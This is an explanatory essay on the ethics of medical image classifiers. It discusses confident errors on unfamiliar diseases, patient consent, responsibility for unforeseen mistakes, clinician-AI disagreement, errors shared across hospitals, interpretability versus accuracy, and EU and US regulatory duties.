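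This reply works against a ban on networks that are more accurate for some groups than others, but it doesn't answer the objection to confident errors. The clinic's patients benefit from the network's right answers, and they would benefit more if its wrong ones came with a warning. Diverse data also helps only groups that somebody can identify and recruit, which excludes patients with a disease that nobody has yet described. The usual safeguard is abstention, where the network declines to classify cases it is unsure about, but this can further lower accuracy for the patients it already serves worst.

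### What patients should be told

Informed consent requires doctors to tell patients what could reasonably change their decision, which seems to include the fact that nobody has tested a tool on people like them. *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models* (2025) reports that patient groups generally wanted to know how uncertain a prediction about them was. A representative of people with Ewing sarcoma, a rare cancer, said that if patients ask, it is "ethically mandatory" to give them all the available knowledge about a model, including this uncertainty. People who join such groups may want more detail than most patients.

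Doctors do not explain the validation of every blood test, and an explanation of distribution shift might not help a patient who has just heard that she may have cancer. A deeper difficulty is that she will naturally want to know how likely the network is to be wrong about her, and there is often no reliable answer. Conformal prediction can guarantee an average success rate, but no general version of it can guarantee a rate for each individual. Kompa and colleagues compare the average rate to the average five-year survival of everyone with a cancer, and the individual rate to a prediction for one patient.

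Hospitals can tell patients in a few sentences whether a program will help to read their image, whether a doctor will read it too, and whether the program was tested on patients like them. A woman with breast implants, for example, might learn that the tests included few women with implants and that she can ask for a second radiologist. Telling her only that the program is 97% confident would be worse, since that figure may be unreliable for an image like hers.

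A patient may have an undiagnosed disease that was missing from the classifier's training data. Nobody can warn her personally about this risk, because anyone who knew she had the disease would not need the classifier. She can only receive a general warning that the classifier may be confidently wrong about conditions it was not trained on. This warning gives her a real choice only if she can refuse the classifier and still get a timely diagnosis.

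Researchers have written little about patient autonomy in medical AI. *Ethical Responsibility in Medical AI* (Martinho, Sobreiro and colleagues, 2026) sorted 187 papers by their main ethical concern and found that 34.8% dealt mainly with transparency and explanation, and 8.6% with patient autonomy. The search favoured clinical and technical journals, so it may have missed work by philosophers and lawyers who have discussed consent at length.

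### Who answers for an error that nobody foresaw

Many philosophers hold that a person is morally responsible for an action only if they had control over it and understood it and its likely consequences well enough, two conditions that *Artificial intelligence in health care* (2020) traces back to Aristotle. Ignorance is an excuse unless it results from negligence.

Suppose a classifier clears a scan that shows a disease absent from its training data, and the patient dies as a result. The developer had never seen an image of the disease. The doctor could not see how the classifier reached its answer and had good evidence that it was usually right. Both seem to have an excuse, so nobody seems to be responsible for the death.

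*Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* (2026) argues that clinicians cannot transfer their accountability to software. It draws on the bioethicist Edmund Pellegrino, for whom a moral agent must understand moral norms, act consciously and take responsibility. Software does none of these things. The paper is right about software, but its conclusion could be harsh on a doctor, who would have to answer for an error that she had no practical means of detecting.

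Even when nobody could have predicted that a network would misread a particular scan, any developer can foresee that a classifier will meet diseases outside its training data and that some of its answers will be confident and wrong. Researchers have published such results for years, so ignorance of the risk is now hard to excuse. The developer can therefore be responsible for failing to test the network on unfamiliar diseases or to state its limits, the hospital for failing to check it on local patients, and the doctor for failing to look at the image herself. Martinho and colleagues similarly divide responsibility between clinicians, institutions and regulators, both before and after an error.

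If everyone involved took reasonable precautions, the error may be a true accident. The patient's family could still deserve compensation, because moral blame and legal liability are separate questions.

Doctors also need to know what to do when they disagree with a network. Grote and Berens (2020), in *On the Ethics of Algorithmic Decision-Making in Healthcare*, argue that machine learning may make diagnosis more accurate but makes it harder to judge how reliable a given diagnosis is. They worry that this undermines the doctor's standing as an expert. Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, discuss Grote and Berens's example of a dermatologist and a network that disagree about a possible skin cancer with similar confidence.

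Suppose a dermatologist is 90% sure that a mole is melanoma and the network is 90% sure that it is harmless. If the two diagnoses were equally likely beforehand, both figures are reliable and the two make mistakes independently, the evidence cancels out and the probability of melanoma is 50%. But if the mole is of a kind unfamiliar to the network, for which its 90% answers are right only 60% of the time, the dermatologist's odds of 9 to 1 fall only to 6 to 1, a probability of 86%. The screen shows "90%" in both cases, so the dermatologist cannot tell from that figure how much weight to give the network's answer.

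Either probability would justify removing the mole, so the doctor in this example does not need to know which is correct. The problem is harder when treatment is dangerous. Pozzi and colleagues imagine a 75-year-old with a small clot in the lung and a history of bleeding. A program recommends a full dose of blood thinners, while the doctor prefers to monitor the patient.

Pozzi and colleagues examine three rules from the literature for handling disagreements between a doctor and a program. The doctor could defer to the program, overrule it or ask another doctor to decide. They report that Grote and Berens consider deference reasonable because the network has probably learned from several experts' opinions. That reason is weak for an unfamiliar disease, about which those experts gave no opinion. Overruling the program discards good advice as well as bad, and asking another doctor is possible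 only if one is available. Pozzi and colleagues conclude that no single rule fits every disagreement and that the doctor and the program may both be wrong. All three rules also depend on the doctor forming a separate view, so they do not help a patient whose doctor has already accepted the program's mistake.

### One error in many hospitals

A paper in the journal *Bioethics*, quoted by HealthExec, contrasts a doctor's mistakes, which affect only that doctor's patients, with the errors of a widely used program, which every hospital may share.

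If a rare disease affects 1,000 patients across many hospitals and each doctor has a 30% chance of missing it, about 300 patients go undiagnosed. If all the hospitals rely on one network that has a 30% chance of being unable to detect the disease, the expected number is also 300, but the actual number is either none or 1,000. A second opinion from an independent doctor reduces the chance of a missed diagnosis to 9%, whereas a second copy of the same network returns the same answer for the same image. Shared errors are therefore worse even when the average number of errors is the same, because patients cannot avoid them by going to another hospital.

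Doctors' errors are not fully independent, because doctors learn from the same teachers and textbooks. For much of the twentieth century, surgeons removed far more tissue than necessary from women with breast cancer because of a theory that clinical trials later disproved. An advantage of a classifier that many hospitals share is that a developer who finds an error can correct it everywhere within weeks. But someone has to find the error first, and for a rare disease that usually requires hospitals to pool their missed diagnoses.

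Another way to limit shared errors is to stop expecting one program to work everywhere. Futoma, Simons and colleagues (2020), in *The myth of generalisability in clinical research and machine learning*, describe a hypothetical program that predicts which patients will catch an infection in hospital. It works at hospital A, which restricts antibiotics, but fails at hospital B, which does not. They argue that hospital A should keep using it, because failure elsewhere does not harm hospital A's patients. In their view, the demand for universal rules often produces programs that are mediocre at many hospitals instead of good at one.

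They allow exceptions for programs intended to reveal how a disease works, which should not depend on local habits, and for medical imaging, where they say broad generalisation may be feasible, for example for diabetic eye disease.

Futoma and colleagues' argument removes one ethical objection, since a hospital does nothing wrong by using a network that would fail elsewhere. It applies less well to cases the network has never encountered, because a patient with an unfamiliar disease can come to the same hospital. They partly address this by asking whether a program is right for the right reasons, which a good local score cannot establish.

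### The case for accepting some confident errors

Critics of medical networks sometimes compare them with an ideal doctor rather than with real doctors, who also make confident errors, as they did in the Israeli study of difficult X-rays. Real doctors do not give a calibrated probability with each diagnosis. They cannot fully explain their reasoning either, although a patient can at least question them. *AI in Cardiac Imaging* (2020) describes the human brain as a "black box" whose owner makes up explanations afterwards.

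Waiting for a doctor also causes harm. Suppose that 50 people waiting for an eye specialist have a disease that threatens their sight, and that eight of them will go blind because of the delay. A network that gives results today and confidently misses five of the 50 does less harm than the wait, even if all five go blind. With these invented figures, waiting is safer only if the network misses more than 16% of the cases. Google's program missed about 9% of sight-threatening cases in the larger Thai study, a smaller share than the specialists who checked its images missed.

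This argument is convincing where the alternative is a long wait. It is weaker in a well-staffed hospital, where a doctor could read every image. It also depends on the miss rate among the people in the queue, which nobody knows until someone has tested the network on patients like them. It justifies using the network, but does not excuse a developer who could have added a useful warning and did not.

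### Reliability or explanation

In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London offered a more general defence of networks that nobody can explain. According to *“Just” accuracy?* (2022), he argues that uncertainty pervades medicine and that doctors often cannot say how or why a treatment works. They prescribed aspirin for pain for decades before anyone understood how it worked. London concludes that patients need accuracy supported by empirical evidence more than they need explanations. A hospital that chose a less accurate program because it was easier to understand would miss diseases that the more accurate one would have found.

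In *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) reject the charge that preferring interpretable programs is a "lethal prejudice". An explanation can expose an error that an accuracy test misses, which is one reason to agree with them. Futoma and colleagues cite a well-known example in which patients with pneumonia were less likely to die if they also had asthma, because hospitals treated them more intensively. A program that learns this pattern can predict deaths accurately but would be dangerous if doctors used it to decide who needs intensive treatment. A doctor who could see the pattern would probably object at once.

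A defender of London's view could answer that the program was accurate on a different question from the one the doctors needed answered, and that a test on the right question would have revealed this. That is true, but someone has to suspect the problem before they can design the test.

Many explanations are post hoc, produced by a second method after the network has given its answer, and they only approximate what the network did. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* (2026) argues that even approximate explanations can make doctors and programs more accurate together and help doctors justify their decisions. In the experiment at Seoul National University Hospital, however, better-written rationales made readers more likely to accept wrong answers, so an explanation attached to a confident error could make the error more persuasive.

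London's standard is also harder to meet than it first appears. Evidence that a program is accurate covers only the kinds of patients it was tested on, so it does not justify trusting an unexplained answer about anyone else. Good evidence is scarce, too. *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced* (2023) observes that researchers rarely study how useful a model is after deployment.

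For patients like those in the training data, a classifier's reliability should probably take priority over explanation, because tests can establish it. For other patients, neither its reliability nor its explanations are dependable, and the most useful protection is a doctor who examines the image independently. *The Deception of Certainty* (2022) argues that people and machines tend to make different kinds of mistakes, so each can correct some of the other's. It also warns that uninterpretable results can displace the doctor's judgement, and the patient then loses that benefit.

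### Legal duties in Europe and the United States

The European Union's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, treats an AI medical device as high-risk if an outside body must assess it before sale. Most software that helps diagnose disease from images is in this category. Article 15 requires appropriate accuracy and robustness throughout the product's life, and resilience to errors and faults, but sets no numerical minimum. The developer must state the accuracy in the instructions, along with foreseeable circumstances that could reduce it. The Act also requires that people be able to oversee the system, disregard its output and remain aware of automation bias.

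These duties are not yet in force for medical devices. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, to 2 August 2028. Developers must already follow the Medical Device Regulation, which requires clinical evidence, surveillance after sale and reports of serious incidents.

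The AI Act only partly meets the ethical demands. It requires developers to disclose known limits to hospitals. Its duty to tell individuals about a high-risk system, however, applies to a separate list of uses, which includes emergency triage but not ordinary diagnosis from images. The Act also does not specifically require a classifier to abstain on unfamiliar images.

In the United States, a developer normally needs a new FDA review before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, federal law has also allowed the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan, in which the developer describes future changes, explains how it will test each one and assesses the risks. If the FDA approves the plan, the developer can make those changes without another review. For example, a plan could allow a developer to retrain a network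 on images from new scanners if the new version passes the agreed tests.

US rules on monitoring depend more on somebody noticing harm. Manufacturers must report to the FDA within 30 days of learning that a device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury, and hospitals must report such events within ten working days. Neither has to report errors that nobody connects with the device. In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA recommended that developers also plan to monitor performance after sale, including changes in the images a device receives, but such guidance is not binding.
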